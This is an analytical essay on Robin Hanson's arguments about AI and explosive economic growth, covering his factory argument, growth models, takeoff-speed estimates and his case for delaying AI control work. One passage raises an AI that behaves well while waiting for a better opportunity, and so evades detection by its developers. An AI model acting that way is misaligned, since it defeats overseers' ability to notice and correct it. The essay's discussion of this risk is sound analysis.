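In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of short answers by AI commentators, Hanson observed that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything needed to build and run more factories, the economy could double every few months with today's technology. But factories need workers, which they can't make, and a human population takes decades to double. Human-level AI would remove this limit because factories could make the workers too.

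A little algebra shows how the doubling time follows. Suppose a factory produces its own cost in value over a time $\tau$, and its owners spend a share $s$ of that value on new factories. Then the stock of factories doubles in

$$T = \frac{\tau \ln 2}{s}$$

If $\tau$ is four months and the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles in just under three months. If they reinvest half, doubling takes five and a half months.

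This argument is better than the historical one because it gives a mechanism that explains why growth is slow now and what would have to change. Hanson also built this mechanism into a formal growth model. But a few months is too optimistic. Much of the value of a factory's products comes from steel, parts and electricity bought from other firms, so the mines, mills and power plants have to double too.

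*The AI Industrial Explosion* checks the argument using US data on what each industry buys from every other. If machines did all the work but technology did not otherwise improve, the economy could double in about a year at the fastest. Reaching that speed would require concentrating output in the industries that matter most for building more machines. If people consume part of the output and save a moderate share, the economy doubles in around two years.

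Energy sets much of this limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a machine-tool plant, taken alone, pays for itself in about a month, while solar electricity takes about 1.6 years. Switching the system to solar electricity lowers its maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year. Hanson's typical factory is therefore a poor guide, because the slowest essential industry strongly affects how fast everything else can grow.

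Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot factories using current physical technology could replicate about once a year. Doubling in days or weeks, the speed Hanson projected in 2000, would come only with machines that build things at a microscopic scale. This last stage has the most speculative evidence, which rests partly on analogies with living things.

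A doubling time of one or two years is several times longer than the one Hanson expects, but the world economy would still grow more than ten times as fast as it does now. The argument also doesn't depend on one firm owning the factories.

Hanson expects the world to change more in five years than it did in the previous three hundred, provided that human-level AI is as cheap to rent as human workers and the economy is open. A machine that could do a worker's job at ten times the wage would not replace many workers. Even cheap AI would multiply slowly if laws kept it from running businesses or kept those businesses from buying land and energy.

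In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the next fifteen years and Hanson could still be right about a fully automated economy.

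### The forecast of 2150

In the same set of answers, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

Hanson left graduate school for AI research in 1983 because new demonstrations convinced him that machines were close to human ability. They weren't, and similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He therefore preferred to watch what people paid for. Human workers earned far more than machines, and AI earned far less than other computers. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income was high, but the share was tiny and "rising very slowly".

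By that measure, the evidence has since gone against Hanson. By 2020, he had bet that the GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and he lost, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020). *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post from May 2026, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%, and that Anthropic then tripled its revenue in a single quarter. Growth at that pace could not last, and it has already slowed. AI still earns well under 1% of world income, but its share is no longer rising very slowly.

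Forecasts from people who follow the technology closely have also moved in the opposite direction from Hanson's. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Software engineering is only one occupation, and the forecast may be too early, but a median of 2150 now looks very hard to defend.

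This mistake doesn't undermine the factory argument, because that argument is about what would happen after human-level AI arrives, whenever that is. Hanson's advice about what to do in the meantime depends much more on when it arrives.

### The case for waiting

Hanson thinks it is too early to put much effort into controlling advanced AI. He told AI Impacts that people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, since resources saved now will have grown by then, though he allowed for exceptions. According to AI Impacts' summary of the interview, he also thinks that far too many of the people who think seriously about the future focus on AI risk.

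Hanson made the case most fully in March 2023, in a post called *AI Risk Again*. He argues that people learn to control things mainly by using them. Nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for the weapons and organizations of the twentieth century, and he thinks we are about as ignorant of the details of future AI. Trying to prepare too early can also do harm. Fear of nuclear disasters led to rules that kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential, and he worries that fear of AI could stop its progress too.

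Hanson expects control to be imperfect. Managers already take some of their organizations' value for themselves, at the expense of owners and customers, and competition keeps these losses tolerable. AI might make the losses two or four times as large, and occasionally a venture would suffer something like a coup. But he thinks humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world. His rejection of a local takeoff therefore supports his case for waiting, because it implies that ventures would stay small.

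Hanson's other reason is that he expects the transition to the next growth mode to last roughly a decade, which he considers "plenty of time" for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal that an AI is not doing what its owners want.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to using past transitions to estimate how long people will have. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would study the effects of the explosion. It wouldn't matter that a bomb can wreck an economy faster than any past economic transition. The post argues that we should study AI the same way, and that nobody has given a rule for when the historical trend applies. It accepts that people in 1500 were equally ignorant of what they would have to control, but argues that they weren't a decade or two away from something much smarter than themselves that could drive them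 extinct.

In the comments, Hanson complained that his critic appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating rates of change. The complaint is fair, because doubts about a ten-year estimate do not justify an estimate of ten days. But the bomb example shows a gap in his argument, since his historical evidence covers how long economic growth takes to accelerate and not how long an AI system with a dangerous fault would remain weak enough for people to correct it.

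Another exchange in the comments was about whether companies would notice if a model became dangerous. A critic wrote that developers had no good way to measure which properties of a model were dangerous, and no automatic way to stop a training run when such properties appeared. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that businesses track their revenue in great detail and would quickly find out if customers were unhappy. This answer works well for ordinary faults but poorly for an AI that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity, since its customers would have nothing to complain about. Hanson argued more convincingly that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, because it was not yet superintelligent then.

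### Whether his own figures leave a decade

Hanson's estimates of the transition's length are about six years in the simulation of May 2000, five in *Testing My Growth Model*, and roughly ten in *AI Risk Again*. The formula from his paper shows what these estimates depend on. The table assumes that the world economy starts out growing at 3% a year and that people first take notice when growth reaches 6%. It gives the time from then until output is twice what it was a year earlier.

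| Doubling time of the new mode | With industry's smooth power (0.094) | With farming's sharp power (2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.5 years | 11 months |
| 2.3 weeks | 2.6 years | 10 weeks |

A decade is about right if the economy's doubling time falls to months, as in the milder projection, and the transition is as smooth as the industrial one. If the doubling time falls to weeks, as in the May 2000 version, even a smooth transition leaves less than three years. Output would then rise by only about 38% in the four years before the first year in which it doubled, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

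The choice of power makes an even bigger difference. Hanson used the value from the industrial transition, which he thought was smoother because farming and industry helped each other. He thought the transition to farming was sharp because farming replaced hunting. In the factory argument, growth takes off when machines can do everything that workers do. If AI does that, the farming transition may be the better precedent, and the warning time shrinks to months or weeks. Anyone who wants to keep the decade of warning has to argue that AI will work alongside people for a long time, or that something else will slow its spread. The figures in the right-hand column are not forecasts, since they apply a power fitted to prehistoric population estimates to a completely different kind of change. They do show that the decade depends on assuming a smooth transition and does not follow from the growth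 rates.

Growth statistics may also be the wrong warning sign to watch. *My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten post from June 2026, gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than one year. On these estimates, AI would probably become superhuman before the economy had finished absorbing human-level AI. A slow economic transition would then leave time to adapt to lost jobs and new industries, but not necessarily to learn how to control the AI systems causing them.

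In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson wrote that another transition, to an even faster growth mode, might plausibly follow within a year or two of the end of the decade. People would have far less time to adapt what they had learned about controlling AI in the first transition to the second.

Hanson's general advice, to work on control once there are real systems to learn from, is still sensible. But it is no longer a reason to wait, because companies now sell AI agents to many customers and researchers can study how those agents fail. In 2023 he could argue that existing chatbots were especially unlike the broadly capable, independent agents that worried his critics. That gap has since narrowed a great deal, more than a century before he expected it to close.

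## How a steady fall in machine costs can produce a jump in growth

Hanson's factory argument explains why growth takes off once machines can do everything that workers do, but not how suddenly this would happen if machines became only a little cheaper each year. Hanson addresses that question in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* with a model economy in which technology improves smoothly and nobody invents AI on any particular date. He announced a first version of the model in September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, though economists usually date it to 2001.

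The model economy is competitive. Every firm can buy the same machines at the same price, so no project has a private lead.

### When a machine worker becomes worth building

Output $Y$ depends on labor $L$, ordinary computers $M$, all other capital $K$ (which includes factories, roads and education) and the general level of technology $A$:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

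The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%, and labor earns a quarter of all output. Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output, perhaps because land is in fixed supply.

Labor comes from humans, $H$, and from machines advanced enough to replace them, $U$. Ordinary computers make human workers more valuable, while the machines in $U$ compete with them.

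People can consume output or invest it. A unit of ordinary capital costs one unit of output, and a computer of either kind costs $P$:

$$Y = C + \dot K + P\,(\dot M + \dot U)$$

Here $C$ is consumption and a dot means the rate of change. The price $P$ falls at a steady rate $q$.

Anyone who buys a machine worker gives up the interest on the money and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. With an interest rate $r$, the machine has to earn $(r+q)P$ a year to be worth buying. A human earns the value of what one more worker adds to output, $\alpha Y/H$. Investors therefore start building machine workers when

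$$\frac{\alpha Y}{H} = (r+q)\,P$$

Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs \$1 million, the interest rate is 5%, and prices halve every two years, which makes $q$ about 35% a year. The machine has to earn roughly \$397,000 a year. If the worker earns \$50,000, nobody buys the machine until its price falls to about \$126,000, which takes six years. The price falls steadily during those years, but no human loses a job to the machine. Once the price drops below that level, investors want as many machines as they can profitably employ.

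### From 4.3% to 45%

The growth rate of output, $g$, is the growth of technology plus the growth of each input multiplied by its exponent:

$$g = g_A + \alpha g_L + \beta g_K + \gamma g_M$$

Investors keep adding ordinary capital until its return equals the interest rate, so its quantity grows as fast as output. They keep spending a constant share of output on computers too, but each computer gets cheaper, so the number of computers grows at $g+q$. Before the threshold, labor grows only as fast as the human population, at a rate $n$. Putting these rates into the equation and solving for $g$ gives

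$$g_{\text{before}} = \frac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma q}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

After the threshold, investors can buy labor as well. The total number of workers, human and machine, then grows at $g+q$, just as the number of computers does:

$$g_{\text{after}} = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)\,q}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$$

The only change is that labor's share has moved from the people, whose numbers grow slowly, to the machines, whose price falls quickly.

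Hanson's example uses shares of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Annual growth rises from $0.0207/0.48$, or 4.3%, before the threshold to $0.1036/0.23$, or 45%, after it. These are continuous rates, so 45% compounds to about 57% over a year.

| Case | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
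|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| After machine workers | 45% | 18 months |
| After, if human-only work keeps a share of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| After, with all three shares 20% higher | 152% | Under 6 months |

The top of the fraction grows fivefold because the fall in computer prices now applies to 27% of the economy instead of 2%. The bottom roughly halves because more output now pays for more workers, who produce more output. Hanson gives the same two reasons in his IEEE Spectrum article. He thought that making workers as quickly as needed could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate, and that the falling cost of computing would add to that.

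Some work might stay human because customers prefer it, as when rich people like having human servants. If such work keeps a share of 0.05, output still doubles in 27 months, and wages rise with it. Without any human-only work, human and machine workers earn the same, so wages halve every two years along with the price of machines. People could still become richer, but only through what they own.

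The last row of the table is the most extreme because small changes in the shares have large effects. Raising them by 20% cuts what is left for fixed inputs from 23% of output to under 8%. Hanson lowers the growth of general technology to keep the earlier growth rate the same, but growth after the threshold still more than triples.

Hanson defended such numbers by pointing to his own projection from historical growth, in which the median estimate was that the economy would be doubling every one to two years by around 2025. That date was too early. The model itself gives no date, because the threshold depends on the cost, including software, of a machine that can replace a worker.

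### When experience makes machines cheaper

So far the price of computers falls at the same rate however many people buy. Hanson also tries a version with *learning by doing*, in which producers improve through practice. General technology rises with all the output ever produced, raised to a power $\varphi$, and the price of computers falls with the number ever made, raised to a power $\psi$. If $\tilde\alpha$ is the share of output still earned by human labor and $\tilde\gamma$ the share earned by machines, steady growth is

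$$g = \frac{\tilde\alpha\, n}{1-\beta-\varphi-\dfrac{\tilde\gamma}{1-\psi}}$$

Hanson sets $\varphi$ to 0.23 and $\psi$ to 0.89, which reproduce the 16-year doubling time and the two-year halving of computer prices. He then moves a little work from humans to machines. When this lowers labor's share from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. The same change in the earlier version reduces it only to 14 years. At a share of 0.24, steady growth is impossible, and output grows faster and faster.

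Such a small change matters because, with $\psi$ at 0.89, each point of output that moves from humans to machines subtracts about nine points from the formula's denominator, which starts at slightly less than nine.

This result is much less believable than the jump to 45%. Hanson's value of $\psi$ means that computer prices fall by 46% each time the total number of computers ever made doubles, and it attributes the whole fall to learning by doing. Taken literally, it also means that growth runs away once machines earn about 3% of output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, put spending on information-processing equipment at just under 2% of US output in 2024, which would leave the economy close to that threshold. If $\psi$ were one half, the threshold would be 13.5%. Hanson treats learning by doing as a demonstration and bases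 his main conclusions on the version with steady price falls.

### Machines taking over one job at a time

In the simple model, a machine that can replace one worker can replace any worker, so the threshold is the same for every job. Hanson knew that this was unrealistic, and his next version has a continuous range of jobs, numbered from 0 to 1. In each job $\theta$, a human can do the work of $a(\theta)$ machines, and Hanson orders the jobs so that this advantage rises from one end of the range to the other. Output is

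$$\ln Y = \ln A + \beta \ln K + \lambda\int_0^1 \ln f(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad f(\theta) = a(\theta)\,h(\theta) + m(\theta)$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the amounts of human and machine labor in each job, and $\lambda$ is the share of output that all the jobs earn together. Within a job, humans and machines are substitutes. Across jobs they help each other, because doing one job better makes the others more valuable.

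Machines take the jobs below some border $b$, and humans keep the rest. At the border, the two are equally good value, so the human advantage there equals the human wage divided by the yearly cost of a machine:

$$a(b) = \frac{\lambda(1-b)\,Y/H}{(r+q)\,P}$$

As machines get cheaper and output per person rises, the border between machine and human work moves up into jobs where humans have a larger advantage. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares this border to a shoreline, with an ocean of machine tasks rising over the land of human ones. A small rise in sea level floods only a little land on a steep coast, but a huge area on a wide plateau. He expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, because they would be about as good as humans at nearly every task.

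The border condition also gives the length of the transition. Let $S$ be the human advantage in the job three-quarters of the way along the range, divided by the advantage in the job one-quarter of the way along. The time machines take to go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% is

$$T = \frac{\ln S + \ln 3}{q + g - n}$$

where $g$ is now the average growth rate over the transition. The $\ln S$ is the extra height the sea has to climb. The $\ln 3$ appears because the people who lose their jobs crowd into the remaining ones, where they hold down wages and so make it less profitable to replace them.

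Hanson's example has a threefold spread, computer prices that halve every two years, and output per person growing by 22% a year. The transition then takes just under four years. He simply assumes the 22%, but the model can supply it. While the border is moving, growth is

$$g = \frac{g_A + \lambda(1-b)\,n + \lambda b\,q + \lambda \dot b}{1-\beta-\lambda b}$$

Hanson's printed equation also subtracts a term for the rising human advantage, but this seems to be a mistake, because the term does not follow from his production function. The results below omit it and use his earlier parameter values, with $\lambda$ at 0.27. They also assume that the human advantage rises by the same percentage from each job to the next.

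| Spread of human advantage, $S$ | Time from 25% to 75% of jobs | Growth rate at 25% | Growth rate at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 45% | 45% |
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 17% | 38% |
| 10 times | 6.1 years | 13% | 34% |
| 100 times | 10.8 years | 11% | 32% |

With no spread, the growth rate is the same 45% as in the simple model. With a threefold spread, output per person grows by about 26% a year on average, so Hanson's guess of 22% was reasonable.

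A wider spread therefore makes the transition longer, but only a very wide one makes it slow. The transition time depends on the logarithm of the spread because machine prices fall exponentially, so going from a tenfold to a hundredfold spread adds less than five years. Even with a hundredfold spread, the economy is growing by 11% a year when machines do a quarter of the jobs, well above any rate the world economy has sustained. How closely real tasks are bunched together is an empirical question outside the model.

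The model also makes the optimistic assumption that the elasticity of substitution between jobs is 1. If it were lower, the jobs that humans keep would hold back output much more.

### The money to build the machines

Hanson considered his model conservative because it has strong diminishing returns and, in the main version, technology that doesn't improve faster as the economy grows. But he also made several assumptions that favor a sudden jump, including that investors can instantly build any amount of capital and put it to work.

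Even if building the machines took no time, people would still have to pay for them. Suppose the interest rate stays two percentage points above the growth rate. Under Hanson's equations, people must then invest about 36% of output before the threshold and about 74% on the path with 45% growth. If they kept investing only 36%, growth would jump to about 14% when the economy crossed the threshold and would still be below 20% ten years later. That is an abrupt transition, since growth more than triples, but output would take far longer than 18 months to double.

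Whether people would invest that much more is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek point out that a higher return on capital could make people save either more or less. Automation might raise saving by shifting income from people who live off wages to people who live mostly off capital, who currently save more. It could also lower saving. In an earlier, longer version of the survey, they describe a model by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which young workers do all the saving, out of their wages. Better robots lower those wages, so the young invest less, and output falls after a brief rise.

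Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, test how much the supply of capital matters. They measure it by how much the capital stock rises when the rent on capital goes up by 1%. In their extreme scenario, which is not a forecast, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the US economy is then growing by 15.4% a year.

| Rise in capital for a 1% rise in its rent | US output in 2030, compared with no AI |
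|---|---|
| 1% | 21% higher |
| 3% (their main case) | 32% higher |
| Unlimited | 43% higher |

Hanson's assumption is closest to the last row. The gain in the first row is half as large, but output is still a fifth higher within a few years. Their model leaves out robots and the tendency of faster growth to raise interest rates, so it does not fully test his.

Hanson also assumes that machines never wear out. If they wore out at 20% a year, they would have to earn $(r+q+0.2)P$ instead of $(r+q)P$, and the economy in the earlier example would reach the threshold about a year later. The steady growth rate afterwards would be the same, because wear adds a constant percentage to the cost of a machine and does not change how quickly that cost falls. Depreciation matters more in models without a fixed input. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines make more machines, and each percentage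 point of depreciation lowers the growth rate by one point.

### If machine prices stop falling

Rising wages would eventually bring the economy to the threshold even if the price of a machine worker never changed, a point Trammell and Korinek credit to Hanson. At 5% interest, a \$2 million robot has to earn \$100,000 a year to be worth buying. If wages start at \$50,000 and grow by 2% a year, they reach that level in 35 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, provided that machines able to do all work are possible at some cost.

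But in Hanson's example, falling prices account for nearly all of the jump that follows. If the price of computers stopped falling once the economy reached the threshold, growth would stay at $0.01/0.23$, or 4.3%. The earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey includes an intermediate case, in which technology keeps improving equipment but not robots. With Hanson's numbers, growth then rises only to 7.4%. This case matters for physical work, because motors and metal parts have not become cheaper nearly as fast as computer chips.

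Hanson's assumption that prices halve every two years has held up well for chips. Halving at that rate means performance per dollar grows by 41% a year. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that it has grown by about 49% a year for AI chips, with a range of 36% to 66%. Better software lowers the cost further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates software's contribution by removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the falling cost of running openly available models.

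The price of renting a chip can still rise when demand outruns supply. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*, reports that a cloud company would charge 17% to 21% more per hour for four Nvidia chips from October 2026. In Hanson's model this can't happen on a steady path, because investors instantly build enough machines to keep rents falling along with machine prices. Real chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand for machine workers would first make computing more expensive and slow the spread of those workers.

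Growth could jump sharply even if machines never became cheaper relative to other goods, provided fixed inputs matter less than Hanson assumed. His figures leave 23% of output for fixed inputs. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources at under 5% and work through a case where it is 5%. In that case, automating labor raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and steady growth rises from about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times. If technology improved by 1% a year, the economy's growth rate would rise from about 1.5% to 20%.

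This makes the jump more robust than Hanson's example suggests, since it can come from cheaper machines or from a small role for fixed inputs. But the jump still requires machines that can make more machines. Hanson assumes that machine workers cost ordinary output, which other machines can help produce. Trammell and Korinek's earlier survey describes a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which making robots also requires labor. In that model, growth continues without more human workers only if one robot, given plenty of equipment, can make more than one robot's worth of new labor. Otherwise robots raise the ceiling on output, but growth stops once output reaches it.

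### What the growth figures would show

Output growth is easy to measure in Hanson's model because the economy produces a single good, but official statistics have to combine many goods. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains that measured growth is an average of each good's growth rate, weighted by spending on that good. If people spend little on the goods whose production is growing fastest, measured growth can slow while growth in the economy's productive capacity accelerates. A real jump might therefore look smaller in official figures than in the model.

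There is little sign of a jump so far. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising, that computers' share of capital is not soaring, and that machines and human workers still mostly complement each other. In Hanson's simple model, the economy looks like this right up to the threshold, so these figures can't be used to predict a jump. In the version with many jobs, growth is already 11% or more by the time machines do a quarter of the work. Today's figures therefore suggest that machines are still well short of that point, but they don't show how quickly the economy would change after reaching it.

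## How quickly AI could go from doing a few tasks to doing most of them

Once machines do a noticeable share of the work, how suddenly economic growth rises depends on how quickly that share grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output triples every year and is added to human output, but the example also works for other growth rates. The post raises the concern that AI could improve gradually and still do little for the economy until it was almost powerful enough to transform the economy. A commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that this depends on how much AI output multiplies each year.

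Let human output stay at $H$, and let AI output $A$ grow $k$-fold each year. Total output doubles over the coming year once

$$H + kA = 2(H + A), \qquad \text{that is, once} \qquad A = \frac{H}{k-2}$$

The faster AI output grows, the smaller it is when the economy begins its first one-year doubling, and the less the economy has changed by then.

| Yearly multiple of AI output, $k$ | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, compared with human output | Rise in total output over the four years before that | Christiano's test |
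|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | On the border |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Fast |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | Fast |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% | Fast |

If human output also grows by 3% a year, the border moves from 3 to about 3.2. If AI output grows tenfold a year, far above that border, it rises from one part in 80,000 of human output to an eighth in four years. Total output then doubles in the next year and grows sixfold the year after. Anyone watching growth statistics would have seen the economy expand by an eighth before the year in which it doubled.

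One rough guide to the actual multiple is the revenue of the leading AI developers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports that this revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year, which is a fast takeoff in the table. But revenue differs from added output, since some of it replaces spending on older software and some customers gain much more than they pay. Revenue is also unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year for the several more years that AI would need to rival human output.

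The reply gives a 40–50% chance of a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, up from 30%. Nearly all of that probability is for cases that only narrowly meet the test. It gives a far more abrupt jump less than a 10% chance.

### What would slow the change or speed it up

Adding the two outputs together assumes that AI and people gain nothing from working with each other. The reply thinks they clearly do, so that together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. A version of the CES formula with an elasticity of substitution of 2 shows how much this matters:

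$$Y = \left(\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{H}\right)^2 = A + H + 2\sqrt{AH}$$

Here $A$ is what the AI systems could produce by themselves. When $A$ is only 1% of human output, total output is 21% higher than it would be without AI, because a little machine help makes people more productive. The benefits start earlier, and each later tripling of $A$ adds proportionally less. If $A$ triples every year, output roughly quadruples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which is clearly a slow takeoff. The border between slow and fast takeoff moves from $A$ growing 3-fold a year to about 5.6-fold a year.

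Even modest complementarity can therefore turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. One kind arises because AI can do short tasks before it can do long ones, so for some years people would handle the long projects and AI would do pieces of them. The reply gives perhaps a 30% chance that this kind alone would be enough to make takeoff slow. Another commenter on the post thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, but that a slow takeoff would be likely if it isn't.

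According to the reply, a shortage of equipment would also slow AI progress. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as researchers, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the progress. Many people working on one problem also get in each other's way. Some of today's speed comes from a steep rise in investment, which becomes harder to keep up once companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

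Other effects would raise the multiple over time. Very few people work on AI research, but a large fraction of AI systems might. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably when AI systems matched millions of human workers, long before they matched billions. Adding AI systems brings in little money today, but according to the reply, it should eventually pay at least as well as adding people. AI's economic value would then grow faster than the computing power behind it.

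The sum above can't include any of this because it takes the multiple as given. Tom Davidson built a model in 2023 to estimate the multiple.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson's 20%-to-100% measure of takeoff counts the cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that uses the brain, including a plumber's judgment about which pipe is leaking. AI could "readily" automate a task if organizations would profit from changing their software and routines to let AI do it, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. There must also be enough computers to run AI for everyone who now does the work.

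He chose 20% because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% the transformation would already be well under way. Workers receive about half of the \$100 trillion world economy, and AI able to take over a fifth of these tasks could add about \$10 trillion a year, according to the full report, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

The model treats progress in AI as growth in *effective compute*, the amount of computation used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of the methods:

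$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Software quality doubles when better methods let developers train an equally good system with half the computation. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from about 10 to 100 million times plausible. If this multiple is $G$ and effective compute in the largest training run grows $m$-fold each year, crossing the gap takes $\ln G/\ln m$ years.

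| Gap | 3.2-fold growth a year | 5-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 5.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 16 years | 11.4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

In Davidson's simplest calculation, with effective compute growing 3.2-fold a year and no help from AI in research, AI took eight years to go from doing a few tasks to doing most of them. Modeling bottlenecks in human research more carefully raised the estimate to about twelve years, and letting AI do part of the research lowered it to five. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median fell to about three years, partly because some runs made research on AI easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of those runs ranged from ten months to twelve and a half years.

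*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* summarizes Davidson's conclusions and gives his odds. Even if progress is continuous, he thinks there is about a 15% chance that AI goes from doing a few tasks to doing most of them in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five. His overall odds are 25% for less than one year, 50% for less than three and 80% for less than ten. He calls these numbers unstable. They are about what AI could do, and he expects firms to take longer to use it.

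The gap in computation between AI that can do a few tasks and AI that can do most of them matters most and has the weakest evidence. One argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and under the usual rules for training AI, a model three times as large needs about ten times as much computation. If chimpanzees could do fewer than 20% of human tasks even after evolving to do them, a tenfold increase might be enough to close the gap. It is also hard to automate a fifth of somebody's job, because the parts depend on one another. Businesses usually need decades to reorganize around partial automation, and if AI improves much faster than that, they may get little use from it until it can do nearly everything.

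But machines have very uneven strengths. Davidson estimates that people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work done in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI has an advantage where there is plenty of training data, where memory helps, and where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out this unevenness because it ranks all minds on a single scale.

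### How the inputs have fared

Davidson wrote before the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT. His model includes a "wakeup" date when impressive demonstrations persuade investors to spend far more. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that he was still speculating about this in January 2023, but it has since happened. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at \$433 million in 2023 and nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

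Training compute has grown faster than Davidson's simplest calculation assumed. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If software quality also doubles every year, roughly the rate Davidson reported, effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross, even without any speedup from AI doing research.

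That pace is hard to maintain. Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while the leading developers take a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that they still have some room to increase their share, but that after that the whole buildout would have to accelerate, when capital spending on AI is already approaching \$1 trillion a year. Epoch AI reports that growth has instead slowed, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold, with software still doubling, closing the same gap would take nearly six years.

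Nobody knows how much of that gap remains. Davidson's median estimate was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations with 2020 methods, which puts AI able to do a fifth of them at $10^{32}$. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about $5\times10^{26}$. Five yearly doublings of software quality make that equivalent to $1.6\times10^{28}$ with 2020 methods, still about 6,000 times too little for a fifth of the tasks. If today's models can already do close to a fifth of cognitive work, Davidson's training requirement was much too high. When Davidson lowers his median for all cognitive tasks to $10^{31}$, his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year rises from 25% to 40%, and his probability of one lasting less than three years rises from 50% to 70%.

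Davidson's model also leaves out training data and the simulated settings in which AI systems practice, though it includes computation and research. These omitted inputs have become more important since 2024, as developers have relied increasingly on *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Davidson's model can represent the resulting gains as better software, but it can't show whether developers will run short of good tasks for AI systems to practice on.

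### Could automation be spread over decades?

If the hardest tasks are far harder to automate than the easiest, AI's effects might be spread over so long a period that growth never becomes extreme. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider this one of the better objections to *explosive growth*, which they define as a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak. In their example, output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, which averages about 12% a year, well below their threshold.

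Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition to full automation would take longer than 30–40 years, their estimate for the slowest realistic case. The widest plausible gap anyone had proposed between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything was about ten billion times as much training computation. Developers would cross that gap in ten years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. At the 3.2-fold annual rate in Davidson's simplest calculation, it would take twenty years, or about thirty if his bottlenecks in human research are included.

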